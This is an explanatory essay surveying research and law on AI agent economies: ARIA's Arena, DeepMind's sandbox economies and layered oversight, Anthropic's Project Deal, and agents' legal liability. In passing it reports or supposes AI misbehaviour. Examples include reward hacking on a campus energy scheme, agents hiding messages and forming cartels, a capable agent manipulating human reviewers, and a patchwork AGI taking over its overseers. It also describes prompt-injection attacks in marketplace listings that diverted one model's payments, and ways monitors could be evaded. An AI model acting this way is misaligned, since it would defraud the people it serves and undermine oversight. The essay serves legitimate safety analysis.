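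The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the example of bad second-hand cars, or "lemons". Gopinathan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their software. A naive buyer was more likely to accept an offer when the price was higher, so the seller asked for high prices whatever the quality. The further the buyer reasoned about the seller's motives, the less a high price persuaded it.

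An agent could use such a check to reject a bad protocol before agreeing to it, but the check depends on the agent's own estimates. In Pact, participants list what they value but not how much, because no sensible negotiator would answer that honestly. The example also treats the final swap of book for money as guaranteed, whereas a real seller could take the money and send nothing.

The language's designers have not yet formally defined what its programs mean or proved that the translation into games is correct, and they report no measurements of how actual agents perform when using it.

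### A small economy with paid attackers

ARIA plans to test these tools in the Arena, a physical space in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy. ARIA says the agents will trade, make payments, operate machines, and sell real products and services. Some teams will compete to run successful organisations, while red teams will earn rewards for finding and demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design and expects to open it in early 2027.

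This changes the plan in ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), which set aside about £10 million for the Arena and described a digital launch in October 2026, with physical challenges to follow. The tentative prizes were £250,000 a quarter, shared among the active challenges, and £1 million for each season's winner.

Agents would get separate scores for completing their tasks and for respecting their security policies. Separate scores make the trade-off visible, since an agent could finish its tasks quickly by telling everyone everything, or leak nothing by never communicating, which would make it useless.

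In one proposed challenge, agents would earn points for finding the items their private lists have in common, and lose points if any of them learned more than that. Cryptographers can do this with a method called private set intersection, but the instructions would not mention it. The challenge would therefore test whether agents realise they need cryptography, as well as whether they can use it. ARIA has also considered asking one automated laboratory to teach a new method to a competitor it doesn't trust.

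Paid attackers would make the Arena more realistic than most of the experiments on agent institutions, which had an honest referee and no outsiders trying to break the rules. The Arena could also help settle whether agents need anything new. If some teams had to rely on ordinary contracts, bank payments and escrow, comparing their results with those of the other teams would show how much the new tools add.

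### Promises that a machine can't check

A smart contract can check a proof that a calculation is correct, but it can't directly check what a lorry is carrying. ARIA therefore funds research on proofs about the physical world, such as tags that nobody can copy and receipts showing that a robot did a particular job.

A £2.4 million ARIA grant funds the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), a research centre that announced its launch in November. In the example from CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, a supplier's agent tells a manufacturer's agent that the supplier's products meet the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are sound. The records behind these claims are confidential. CCTI wants to bind the data to its sources and then prove the claims without disclosing the records. It hypothesises that this would let agents reach agreements they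 otherwise would not.

Such proofs would help the restaurant chain before it signs. They might also show that 200 genuine chairs arrived on the right day. But a sensor can give accurate readings from the wrong machine, and no sensor can settle whether the chairs are "suitable for a busy restaurant" if the parties disagree about what that means.

One answer is to write the agreement as both legal prose and code. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian* reports on a contract between two incorporated agents that is meant to work this way. The code can release a payment on the agreed date, and a court can read the prose if, for example, the chairs one agent bought from the other fall apart. This seems sensible, but it relies on an existing court for the promises that the code can't handle.

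### Binding an agent to the wrong thing

If your agent misunderstands you, a binding contract makes matters worse. You might say "give the trial whatever it needs", meaning only the yes-or-no answer, and the agent might agree to send your full record. Even if every later step worked perfectly, the trial would still get information you wanted to keep private.

ARIA itself raises this problem, asking whether agents can help people discover what they want, fill in gaps and resolve contradictions without asking too many questions. But it expects to spend most of its funding for tools on negotiation and security reasoning rather than on gathering requirements. A simple precaution would be to limit what an agent can commit to without asking, as the manager did with the budget for the chairs.

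Secrecy creates a different danger, because the technology that hides your kidney results could also hide an agreement between furniture makers to raise prices. ARIA acknowledges that teaching agents cryptography may help them form cartels against people. Its list of agents' advantages over humans includes the ability to hide messages inside innocent-looking ones.

Credible commitments may help cartels even more than secrecy does. Each of the two furniture makers that divided the market could gain $200 in a round by cheating the other. If both deposited $500 in a smart contract that confiscated a cheater's deposit, the temptation would disappear. Competition authorities could still watch prices and quantities, as the Oracle program did, but they could no longer count on the makers to betray each other.

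ARIA plans a safety committee to give independent opinions on the Arena's rules and on challenges that could produce harmful abilities. It also plans to release most of the programme's work openly after 60 days, with delays for dangerous vulnerabilities. These measures cover the contests and the release of the tools, but they do little to control how people use an open-source tool afterwards.

### Whether coordination can be separated from the rest

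In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but how much value they created depended on the models' capability. Even if a secure protocol ensures that a weak agent gets what it agreed to, the agent may still have agreed to a bad deal.

Alignment is harder to set aside, because a contract constrains only the behaviour its drafters anticipated. A misaligned agent could follow your policy on health data exactly and still steer you towards a trial that pays its developer. It could also write the policy badly, since the same agent may both gather your requirements and negotiate on your behalf.

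ARIA replies partly that other people are working on alignment. It tells applicants that Scaling Trust "is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage, and it directs them to Safeguarded AI, another of its programmes. It also argues that agents are coming anyway, so somebody should build the infrastructure to make their dealings secure.

That is a reasonable way to divide up research, and ARIA claims only that work on coordination can start now, not that coordination is enough by itself. The separation works best for limits that somebody can state in advance and a machine can check, such as a maximum price or a ban on revealing a test result. Such limits make a badly behaved agent much less dangerous, but you still depend on the agent to understand what you want and pursue it within them.

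## Google DeepMind's proposals for agent economies with boundaries

ARIA's tools would protect agents' individual dealings, but agents can keep every promise and still cause a crisis together. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow, and share prices suddenly collapsed. Researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind worry that AI agents could cause similar crashes and that the damage would spread to the rest of the economy. They propose putting a boundary around the agents' markets and designing the rules inside it.

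Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term sandbox economy for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. In computing, a sandbox is an enclosed space where a program can run without affecting anything outside. An agent economy may be much less enclosed than that, so the researchers ask how permeable its boundary is, meaning how much events on either side affect the other. They also distinguish intentional economies, which somebody designed, from emergent ones, which grow out of many separate decisions. These examples fit the four combinations:

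| | Little crosses the boundary | Much crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | The simulated Nepalese town, whose rupees buy nothing in real shops | ARIA's planned Arena, where agents will sell real products |
| Emergent | Agents trading a token that no ordinary business accepts | Agents paying by card in ordinary online shops |

Agents that pay by card in ordinary shops are hardly in a sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues accept that in an emergent and fully permeable economy, agents are just taking part in the existing one. They expect something close to this unless somebody intervenes, because no single company controls how permeable the economy is. If a restaurant chain keeps its agent inside a closed market, its rivals can still send theirs to every supplier on the internet. The chain loses good offers, and a crash among its rivals' agents can still hurt it. The prediction looks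 right so far, since the main payment protocols use ordinary cards and stablecoins.

A separate currency for agents could make the boundary less permeable. Agents would trade in credits, and a supervised exchange would convert credits into dollars. If prices swung wildly, the exchange could close, which would keep many of the losses in credits. Closing it would not prevent every loss outside the agent economy, because a restaurant that had paid credits for vegetables might still not receive them.

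### An auction with equal budgets

Agents could also increase inequality. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Users who gain from these deals can then afford even better assistants. The researchers borrow their proposed remedy from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined dividing resources fairly through an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount to spend.

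Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe share 150 hours on a fast computer and 150 searches of a private database. Each one's agent gets 100 credits, which are good for nothing else. Ana needs only computing, Ben needs only searches, and Chloe finds an hour and a search equally useful. The auctioneer adjusts the two prices until the agents want to buy exactly what is available, which happens when an hour and a search each cost one credit:

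| | Hours | Searches | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ben | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Chloe | 50 | 50 | 100 |

This result passes what Dworkin called the envy test, because nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover credits to their own. Now suppose they bid in dollars instead, and Ana and Ben have $100 each while Chloe has $10,000. If they all spend everything, an hour costs $34 and Ana gets about three hours. Equal budgets therefore make a large difference when wealth is very unequal.

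They do much less about unequal agents. Suppose Ana needs only hours, but her agent wrongly concludes that she needs searches too and spends 50 credits on each. Chloe's agent buys 100 hours and no searches, and both prices stay at one credit. Ana would rather have Chloe's 100 hours than her own 50 hours and 50 searches, so the auction fails the envy test.

Even if all three agents bid perfectly, Chloe's agent might complete a calculation in half the time Ana's needs. Chloe's 50 hours would then be as productive as Ana's 100, and Chloe has 50 searches as well. The allocation would still pass the envy test, because Ana wouldn't swap 100 hours for 50. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid more cleverly and get more out of what they buy, and that the auction ignores people who have no agent or don't want one to take part.

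Somebody also has to decide who gets a budget. If Chloe secretly registers as ten people and receives 1,000 credits, the price of an hour rises to four credits and Ana's share falls from 100 hours to 25. The researchers suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person. BrightID checks this through a person's connections to people it has already verified, and Worldcoin scans the iris. Neither method helps decide whether a restaurant chain with 40 branches should get one budget or 40.

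The participants may also trade outside the boundary. Ana could accept $500 from Chloe by bank transfer and use her credits to run Chloe's calculations. Both might be happier, but access to the computer would again depend on dollars. The organisers could ban such deals, but they could tell from the auction's records only that Ana bought and used some hours.

### Markets with a public mission

A market can also steer agents towards something the public wants, such as cleaner energy. In a "mission economy", an idea the researchers take from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, rewards depend on progress towards that goal. They suggest starting with small trials, in which agents might manage a university campus's electricity, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water supply.

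On the campus, each building's agent might earn credits by using less electricity than usual at busy times. Somebody has to define "usual", and if the definition is based on recent use, an agent could waste electricity on Monday so that normal use on Tuesday looked like a saving. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger, which AI researchers call reward hacking, and say that designers need to choose goals and rewards carefully.

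They also report criticisms of mission-oriented policy that Kirchherr and others made in 2023, before anyone proposed it for agents. A government may reduce a complicated problem to one target, favour particular industries, or overlook local groups already working on the problem. Progress on one goal may also harm another, for example if an environmental programme slows growth in poorer countries. The researchers accept that such missions have yet to succeed in many of the areas where people have proposed them.

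They hope agents will be easier to coordinate than people, whose motives are more complicated. This may be true of agents run by a single public body, but an agent that works for the furniture maker also acts on the maker's motives. If the mission pays less than an ordinary order for chairs, the maker will tell its agent to take the order instead.

### Portable records and automatic overseers

To help buyers find reliable sellers, the researchers also propose verifiable credentials, which are signed digital statements about an agent. A marketplace might sign a statement that the furniture maker has delivered 40 orders. The maker's agent stores the statement and shows it to the restaurant chain's agent, which checks the signature and decides whether to trust the marketplace. The maker could take its record to a different marketplace.

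A weakness is that the maker chooses which credentials to show. It could show the chain credentials for 40 deliveries without revealing that there were 60 orders. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to sign a statement that included the failures, and buyers would have to insist on seeing it.

Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people can't check each one as it happens. Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. Automated programs enforce simple rules and flag suspicious activity. A second set of programs can freeze an account or payment while they gather evidence. Human experts handle only the most difficult or serious cases.

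Suppose agents make a million deals a day, the overseers flag 1% of them, and the second level passes 1% of those to human experts. The experts get a manageable 100 cases, but software decides the other 9,900 flagged deals without them. If the software wrongly freezes the furniture maker's account, the maker needs a way to appeal to a person.

### When the group can do what its members cannot

A market could also become dangerous by working too well. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a "patchwork" of narrower agents that can do together what none can do alone. Most safety research assumes that AGI will be a single system.

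In the paper's example, an orchestrator needs a financial report. One agent finds the company's filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes and runs code to analyse them. The orchestrator combines the results. None of the four could have produced the report alone. If a network could do this in enough fields, it would have general abilities even though no member did. Krier, a co-author of the paper, makes a similar point in the essay on bargaining, comparing talk of AGI as a single entity to talk of "Finance" as a single thing.

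If this is right, testing every agent separately could miss the danger. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a group can suddenly become much better coordinated just because an operator improves how messages and tasks pass between agents. The agents themselves stay the same, so tests of individual agents would not detect the change. The model shows how such a jump could happen, but not that real networks behave this way.

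Some of the argument for a patchwork is already out of date. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not complete programming tasks that took a person more than three hours. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has since translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. They also observe that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, because they are usually general models with different prompts. Groups of such agents gain mostly from working in parallel. This fits the comparisons in which groups often did no better than a single model with the same amount of computation.

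Cost is a stronger reason to expect specialist agents. A restaurant doesn't need the most capable model to check whether a delivery has arrived, and a smaller one may do the job for less. It is much less clear whether networks of cheap specialists will also be more capable than the best single model. There is reason to monitor groups of agents either way, because they can collude or crash a market long before they have general intelligence.

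Genewein and colleagues consider both markets of independent agents and centrally directed copies of one agent. They suggest that central control might work better for AI than for people. Large human organisations need layers of managers because nobody can talk to thousands of employees at once, but an AI chief executive might come close to doing so. The researchers ask which form will arise in which situations and how people might influence the outcome, without predicting that either will prevail.

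The operator of a bounded market can see and charge for transactions among a thousand independent agents. But if one company runs a thousand copies of an agent, the copies can divide up work without buying or selling anything, and the operator may see only one participant. Market rules would then also require some way to inspect large companies from the inside.

### Four layers of protection

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes defence in depth, which means using several kinds of protection in case one fails:

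| Layer | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour difficult or expensive | An agent leaves a deposit before a risky job and loses it if it acts maliciously |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | Authorised people can reliably stop any agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | Catch dangers that the rules did not anticipate | Software looks for groups of agents that are rapidly gaining abilities together |
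| Regulation | Bring in outside authority | A court can treat a group of agents as it treats a company, and insurers charge more for riskier agents |

Some of the market rules would make agents pay when they burden others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with repetitive text makes the database slower and less accurate for everyone, so the database could charge more for text that resembles what it already holds. The researchers also consider a tiny tax on each interaction. At one cent a message, contacting 400 furniture makers would cost $4, and sending a million messages would cost $10,000. Such a tax might have spared the contractors whose inboxes overflowed when every customer had an agent.

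Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses one attack in ten, and the failures are independent, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all of them. But the monitoring layer would rely on records from the market layer, so an attacker who could falsify those records might get past both. The layers would also be less independent if the automatic overseers ran on the same model as the agents they watched.

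Another difficulty is how much the agents should know about the rules. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep some triggers secret, because an agent that knows the exact limit can stay just below it. They would also withhold details of the market's architecture and monitoring. *AgentCity* (2026), a rival design, requires human principals to write rules that anyone can read and audit and that agents can't change. The governance graph also relied on a public document. Secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder for the furniture maker to tell whether the operator treated it fairly. A reasonable compromise might be to publish what the rules prohibit and keep secret only which transactions the overseers will examine, as tax authorities do.

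Researchers also disagree about how much the individual agents matter. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) argues that the solution is infrastructure that works regardless of an agent's training or intentions. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for similar infrastructure but says the agents must also be individually safe, because the infrastructure's effectiveness depends on them. The second position seems more realistic, because a market's rules constrain only the behaviour that somebody anticipated.

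### The price of a boundary

The boundary has a drawback, which Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. Agents are useful because they can affect the real world, but they can also do harm through every route they use to affect it. In a sealed market, the restaurant chain's agent could only practise buying chairs. To get real ones, it has to send an order and a payment across the boundary. A person could approve each order, but a busy market would produce more requests than people could read, and a capable agent might learn to manipulate the reviewers.

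Boundaries between agents can also fail, as they did for OpenAI's 1,200 agents in July 2026. The operator of a real market would have many more connections to watch.

If the boundary brings fees and delays, companies will also be tempted to stay outside. The researchers worry that careful agents will lose business to careless ones, because safety checks take time and computing power. They suggest safety certificates, which might let careful agents charge more. That could work when the buyer bears the risk. The restaurant chain might pay extra for an agent that won't leak its bank details, but it has less reason to do so for one that won't help crash the market, since most of that damage would fall on other people.

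*Virtual Agent Economies* raises the possibility that governments could close this gap by making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. The boundary would then depend on ordinary law, and countries would have to agree on that law, because agents could otherwise register wherever the rules were weakest.

Whoever ran the system could set budgets, choose missions, issue credentials and freeze accounts. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or even a patchwork AGI, might take control of the system and disable it or turn it against others. They call for ways to keep its operators accountable but don't say who the operators should be.

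### What researchers have tried since

Nobody appears to have run an agent economy of this kind at scale, and *Distributional AGI Safety* says many of its measures are not yet fully developed. Rival proposals have the same problem. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes testing agents before allowing them to take on more economic activity, and includes mathematical proofs about its design. But the proofs rest on idealised assumptions, and the paper says simulations or pilots are still needed to show how the design performs when agents behave strategically. It leaves open how to stop agents from coordinating their bids or creating harmful sub-agents.

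In June 2026 Google DeepMind and other funders offered up to $10 million for research on large groups of agents. According to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), nobody yet has the tools to predict, measure or monitor sudden changes in what such groups can do. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million, so the fund could pay for about ten of the largest. The funders expected to name the recipients in autumn.

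Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* puts test environments first, on the grounds that researchers will struggle to compare rules or methods of oversight without realistic and repeatable ones. It calls for environments in which advanced agents interact for long periods with realistic tools, memories and budgets. Such tests could show whether equal budgets or automatic overseers work as intended. They would be less useful for predicting whether companies would stay inside a boundary, because agents in a laboratory have no rival market to join.

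Schmidt Sciences names *Distributional AGI Safety* as one of the inspirations for its call, but takes a more modest approach. It says that testing and strengthening the protocols companies already depend on is more practical than replacing them. That favours adding better credentials, deposits and monitoring to the markets agents already use over persuading everyone to move into a separate economy.

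## Anthropic's Project Deal and legal responsibility for agents' bargains

In December 2025, Anthropic tested AI agents in a classified-ads market, one of the simplest kinds people already use. For a week, 69 employees in its San Francisco office let Claude, the company's AI model, sell their unwanted belongings and buy other people's. Each had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed each of them for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. One employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Each employee's answers became their agent's instructions.

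The agents posted ads, haggled and closed deals in the office's messaging app. They had no set procedure for negotiating, and nobody could step in or approve a deal. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them. Most participants seemed satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The short interviews left gaps in what the agents knew, and one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

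The market worked without a purpose-built coordination layer, but running it within one office provided much of what such a layer would. Participants were colleagues, Anthropic kept the accounts, and anyone who failed to bring the goods would have had to face the buyer at work. The experiment therefore shows that agents can find and agree on deals, but it does not show that strangers could rely on those deals.

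### A disadvantage that people did not notice

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of the four markets, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest. When the same item sold in both of these markets, once through each model, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Anthropic estimated that Opus paid $2.45 less than Haiku when buying. Both differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

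An agent's instructions mattered much less than the model it ran on. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on what it paid as a buyer, or on what it earned as a seller once Anthropic accounted for the seller's higher asking prices.

The survey showed participants the results of all four markets, but they hardly noticed the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance. Perhaps a few dollars on a secondhand toy didn't matter to them. But if people can't spot the difference when they see both results, they are unlikely to spot it in a real market, where they see only one.

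### What went wrong in a larger market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulated market, built mostly by researchers at Microsoft. Agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as tacos and outdoor seating, and got no value from a purchase that lacked any of them.

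When the researchers gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When agents had to search for themselves, longer lists of search results led to worse choices. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

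A likely reason is that agents usually took the first offer without waiting for a second. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. In a similar test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical. If they were also identical here, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer. But when offers differ, this habit gives an advantage to the restaurant that replies fastest. A marketplace could remove that advantage by delivering offers in batches, as economists have proposed for stock exchanges.

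Some businesses also lied. A restaurant might invent a Michelin listing, or hide a sentence in its description instructing every agent to choose it, a trick known as prompt injection. Hidden instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly everything. Better models may be a good defence against lies, but they did less to prevent hasty choices. In some tests, Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at waiting for other offers.

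### Who is responsible for the bike

Celine's agent advertised the folding bike as about ten years old and in need of some repairs, and asked for $75. Rowan's agent offered $55, pointing to the tyres and the latch, and the agents settled on $65. Neither Celine nor Rowan approved the deal, but under American law it would probably still be a binding contract if they were strangers. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two people's software can form a contract even if neither person reviews what it did.

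Suppose Rowan had set a limit of $50 and the cowboy were a human employee. Under agency law, the employee would have actual authority to spend up to $50, so Rowan wouldn't automatically have to pay $65. But under the doctrine of apparent authority, Rowan would have to pay if Rowan's own conduct had led Celine to reasonably believe that the employee could agree to that price.

Claude isn't an agent in the legal sense. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, a leading scholar of agency law, who points out that legal agency is a relationship between two persons. A human agent owes duties to the principal, can be liable for losses, and needs assets to pay for them. Claude has no assets, so DeMott regards it as a tool that a developer creates and a user deploys.

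DeMott thinks apparent authority could still help courts hold users responsible for such tools. Mik replies that courts may not need it, because the user of a tool is responsible for what it does anyway. Apparent authority also depends on what the other side believed, and when two AI agents strike a deal, there may be no person on the other side who believed anything. The simplest answer is that Rowan sent the offer using software and has to honour it, like someone who types the wrong bid in an online auction. Rowan would have a better defence if Celine knew about the $50 limit, or if the agent had offered $6,500, an obvious mistake.

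Now suppose Celine's agent had said the latch was new. This is realistic, because another agent in Project Deal invented a story about moving into a new home while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog. If Rowan relied on the false description, Rowan could usually cancel the deal and get the money back, even if Celine had never mentioned the latch to Claude. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount. A Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and made the airline pay.

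If the latch broke and injured Rowan, product liability might also apply. It makes businesses pay for injuries and damage that their defective products cause, so it would mainly concern the bike's manufacturer. It probably wouldn't reach Celine, a private person selling an old bike, though she might be liable for carelessness. To claim against Anthropic, Rowan would have to persuade a court that Claude counts as a product, that it was defective, and that the defect led to the injury. Product liability generally doesn't cover bad bargains, so it would be little use for recovering an extra $15.

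Finally, suppose the ad contained a hidden instruction that made Rowan's agent pay $100. A buyer can normally cancel a deal obtained by fraud. A court would have to accept that deceiving Rowan's software amounts to deceiving Rowan, which seems a small step. But Rowan would first have to discover the trick.

### The case for relying on existing law

Ordinary contract law gives fairly clear answers to most of these questions about the bike, so legal frameworks for models that transact on people's behalf seem to exist already, although Anthropic writes that they "simply don't exist yet". According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), agents can't bear legal responsibility themselves under existing American law, but this leaves no gap if a person or a company always bears it for them.

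On this view, courts, insurers and firms may be all the institutions that agents need. A furniture maker that has to honour its agent's promises has good reason to limit what the agent can promise. An insurer that covers the maker's losses can charge more if the maker sets no limits. Nobody has to work out what the agent intended or give it a bank account.

An American appeals court took a similar approach in August 2026 in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's web browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant broke its terms of service and did not identify itself as an AI agent. In March a lower court found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even if the users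 had agreed, and temporarily barred the assistant from the site.

The appeals court lifted the ban. It concluded that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The ruling concerns a federal law against computer intrusion, so it doesn't decide who must pay when an agent buys the wrong thing. The judges noted that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on how to divide responsibility for AI agents, the law firm ZwillGen reports. The decision still favours treating agents as tools, and it makes it harder for a website to use this law to exclude agents that don't identify themselves.

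Hadfield and Koh doubt that holding users liable for their agents' actions will always work. The law rarely holds people liable for events they could neither foresee nor prevent, and users are giving agents ever broader instructions. This objection is weaker for contracts, because a seller who promises a bike usually has to deliver it or pay damages, whoever is at fault. It is stronger if someone tells an agent to "go make $1 million" and the agent copies a competitor's patented design.

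### Registering agents

Treating agents as tools also assumes that the other party can find the user. Rowan knows where Celine works, but a stranger on the internet may know only an agent's name. So even if existing law has the right rules, Hadfield and Koh's argument that markets rest on legal identity still matters. They point out that in ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or go to court to enforce a contract. A company's registration lists an address for legal papers, so a customer can sue it without tracking down its shareholders.

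Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes something similar for agents:

1. A law requires every agent that acts in the market to have a public registration. If the law makes users or developers liable, the registration names the person or company responsible.
2. Anyone who deals with the agent has to check that its registration is valid, much as employers have to check that a new employee may legally work.
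3. If the agent breaks the rules, the government can revoke its registration. Law-abiding businesses then stop dealing with it, so revocation works as an off-switch.

The checks make evasion difficult without requiring the government to watch every agent, but they would be excessive for a $65 bike. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a lighter version that came out of a workshop in August. An agent would carry an identifier that works like a licence plate. The identifier reveals nothing by itself, but a third-party registry records whose agent it is and can disclose this through a legal process if the agent causes harm. The other party decides how much to check, so it might check nothing for a small purchase and demand proof of authority for a large transfer.

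This version needs no new law and could start with voluntary adoption, but a fraudster has no reason to register unless others refuse to deal with unregistered agents. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach suggests offering limited liability to owners who register, as company law does, and letting courts remove it to enforce the rules. That might attract more owners, but it could leave the victims of an expensive mistake without full compensation.

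Some proposals go further and would make the agent, or a company it runs, legally responsible. Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July 2026, and Argentina's congress was considering a similar bill in August. Hadfield and colleagues note that such an entity could sign contracts, pay taxes and face lawsuits in its own name. They also warn that people could use it to escape liability, and that existing law may make it unnecessary. If an agent owed Rowan $65 but owned nothing, Rowan could sue it but couldn't collect the money, so the law would have to require assets or insurance.

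Legal responsibility for agents would also require identifying which agent did what. *How to Count AIs* distinguishes thin identification, which ties an action to a human principal, from thick identification, which identifies the AI itself. Thin identification is enough for the bike deal, because Rowan only needs to find Celine. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) argues that thick identification matters if the law tries to deter agents directly, since "Punishing Claude to deter Qwen would do no good." Thick identification is difficult when agents can copy, split and merge.

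### Tools for identifying agents, separating them and undoing their mistakes

Registration is only part of what agents need, according to Chan, Wei and colleagues in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). They think agents need infrastructure for attribution, for shaping how agents interact, and for detecting and remedying harm. They compare this to road safety, where training improves individual drivers, as it does individual agents, but roads also need traffic lights and emergency lanes.

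For attribution, they propose identity binding, which verifies a person's or company's identity and links it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity without making it public, just as an internet provider knows which customer used an IP address and can tell the police. But leaks or misuse could expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers.

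A website could shape interactions by giving agents a separate entrance, which Chan and colleagues call an agent channel. Suppose a malicious message with instructions to buy gift cards spreads from one shopping agent to the next. An online shop could close its agent channel while people continued to shop. This works only if agents use the channel, and they can increasingly use the same web pages as people. The shop could attract agents to the channel with faster service, but the Amazon ruling may make it harder to force them to use it.

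A rollback remedies harm by canceling or reversing what an agent did. Rowan and Celine could agree in advance to reverse the payment if an independent monitor found that one agent had manipulated the other. Rowan would then get the $100 back without proving fraud in court. However, a seller can't plan well if any sale may be undone, and users may supervise their agents less carefully if mistakes cost them nothing. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with a deductible, so that users still bear part of the loss. Some harms, such as injuries, can't be reversed.

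Rollbacks are useful even if only a few companies adopt them, whereas an identifier is useful only if others recognise it. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm as less mature than other kinds. The refund procedures of banks and card networks are an obvious place to start.

### Harms that courts handle badly

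A court can't help Rowan if nobody can find the seller. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers a way to trace some agents without registering them all. Someone dealing with an unknown agent gives it text containing a distinctive marker, and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for the marker to find the account. This worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade it, and more elaborate markers withstood attempts to remove them. But it only works if the supplier keeps records and cooperates. A fraudster who runs a freely available model on a private computer has no such supplier, so traders may be better protected by refusing to deal with unidentified agents.

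Even perfect attribution may not be enough when many agents cause harm together. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes purchasing agents, each tasked with finding the lowest price, that agree among themselves on the most they will pay suppliers. If restaurants' agents did this to the furniture maker, a court could treat the agreement as one between the restaurants, because their tools made it. Liability is harder to establish if the agents never communicate. In the governance graph experiment, pairs of firms divided a market just by watching each other's prices and quantities. Competition law usually requires some kind of agreement, so knowing who owned every agent would not establish that any owner had broken the law. Someone would have to watch the whole market and have the power to change its rules.

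Small losses are a more common problem. If an agent wrongly charges 10,000 customers $5 each, they lose $50,000 in total, but hardly anyone will go to court over $5. Existing institutions can adapt to some of this. The tribunal that ruled against Air Canada handles small claims online, a class action can combine many claims, and a bank can refund a payment without a trial. However, PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Signed spending limits like the ones in AP2 could supply the missing evidence.

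Agents' speed is harder to adapt to, because an agent can make thousands of purchases before a judge reads the first complaint. A bank or marketplace could freeze the account much sooner, as in the oversight scheme that Tomašev and colleagues propose.

None of these remedies would help Celine if Haiku sold the bike for $38 when Opus could have got $65. Haiku would not have lied or broken any instructions, and bargaining less well than another model isn't illegal. Before a deal became final, a marketplace could show the seller recent sale prices for similar bikes. This would need no court or registry, but it would bring back the human approval that Project Deal did without.

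## A scientific journal designed for AI agents

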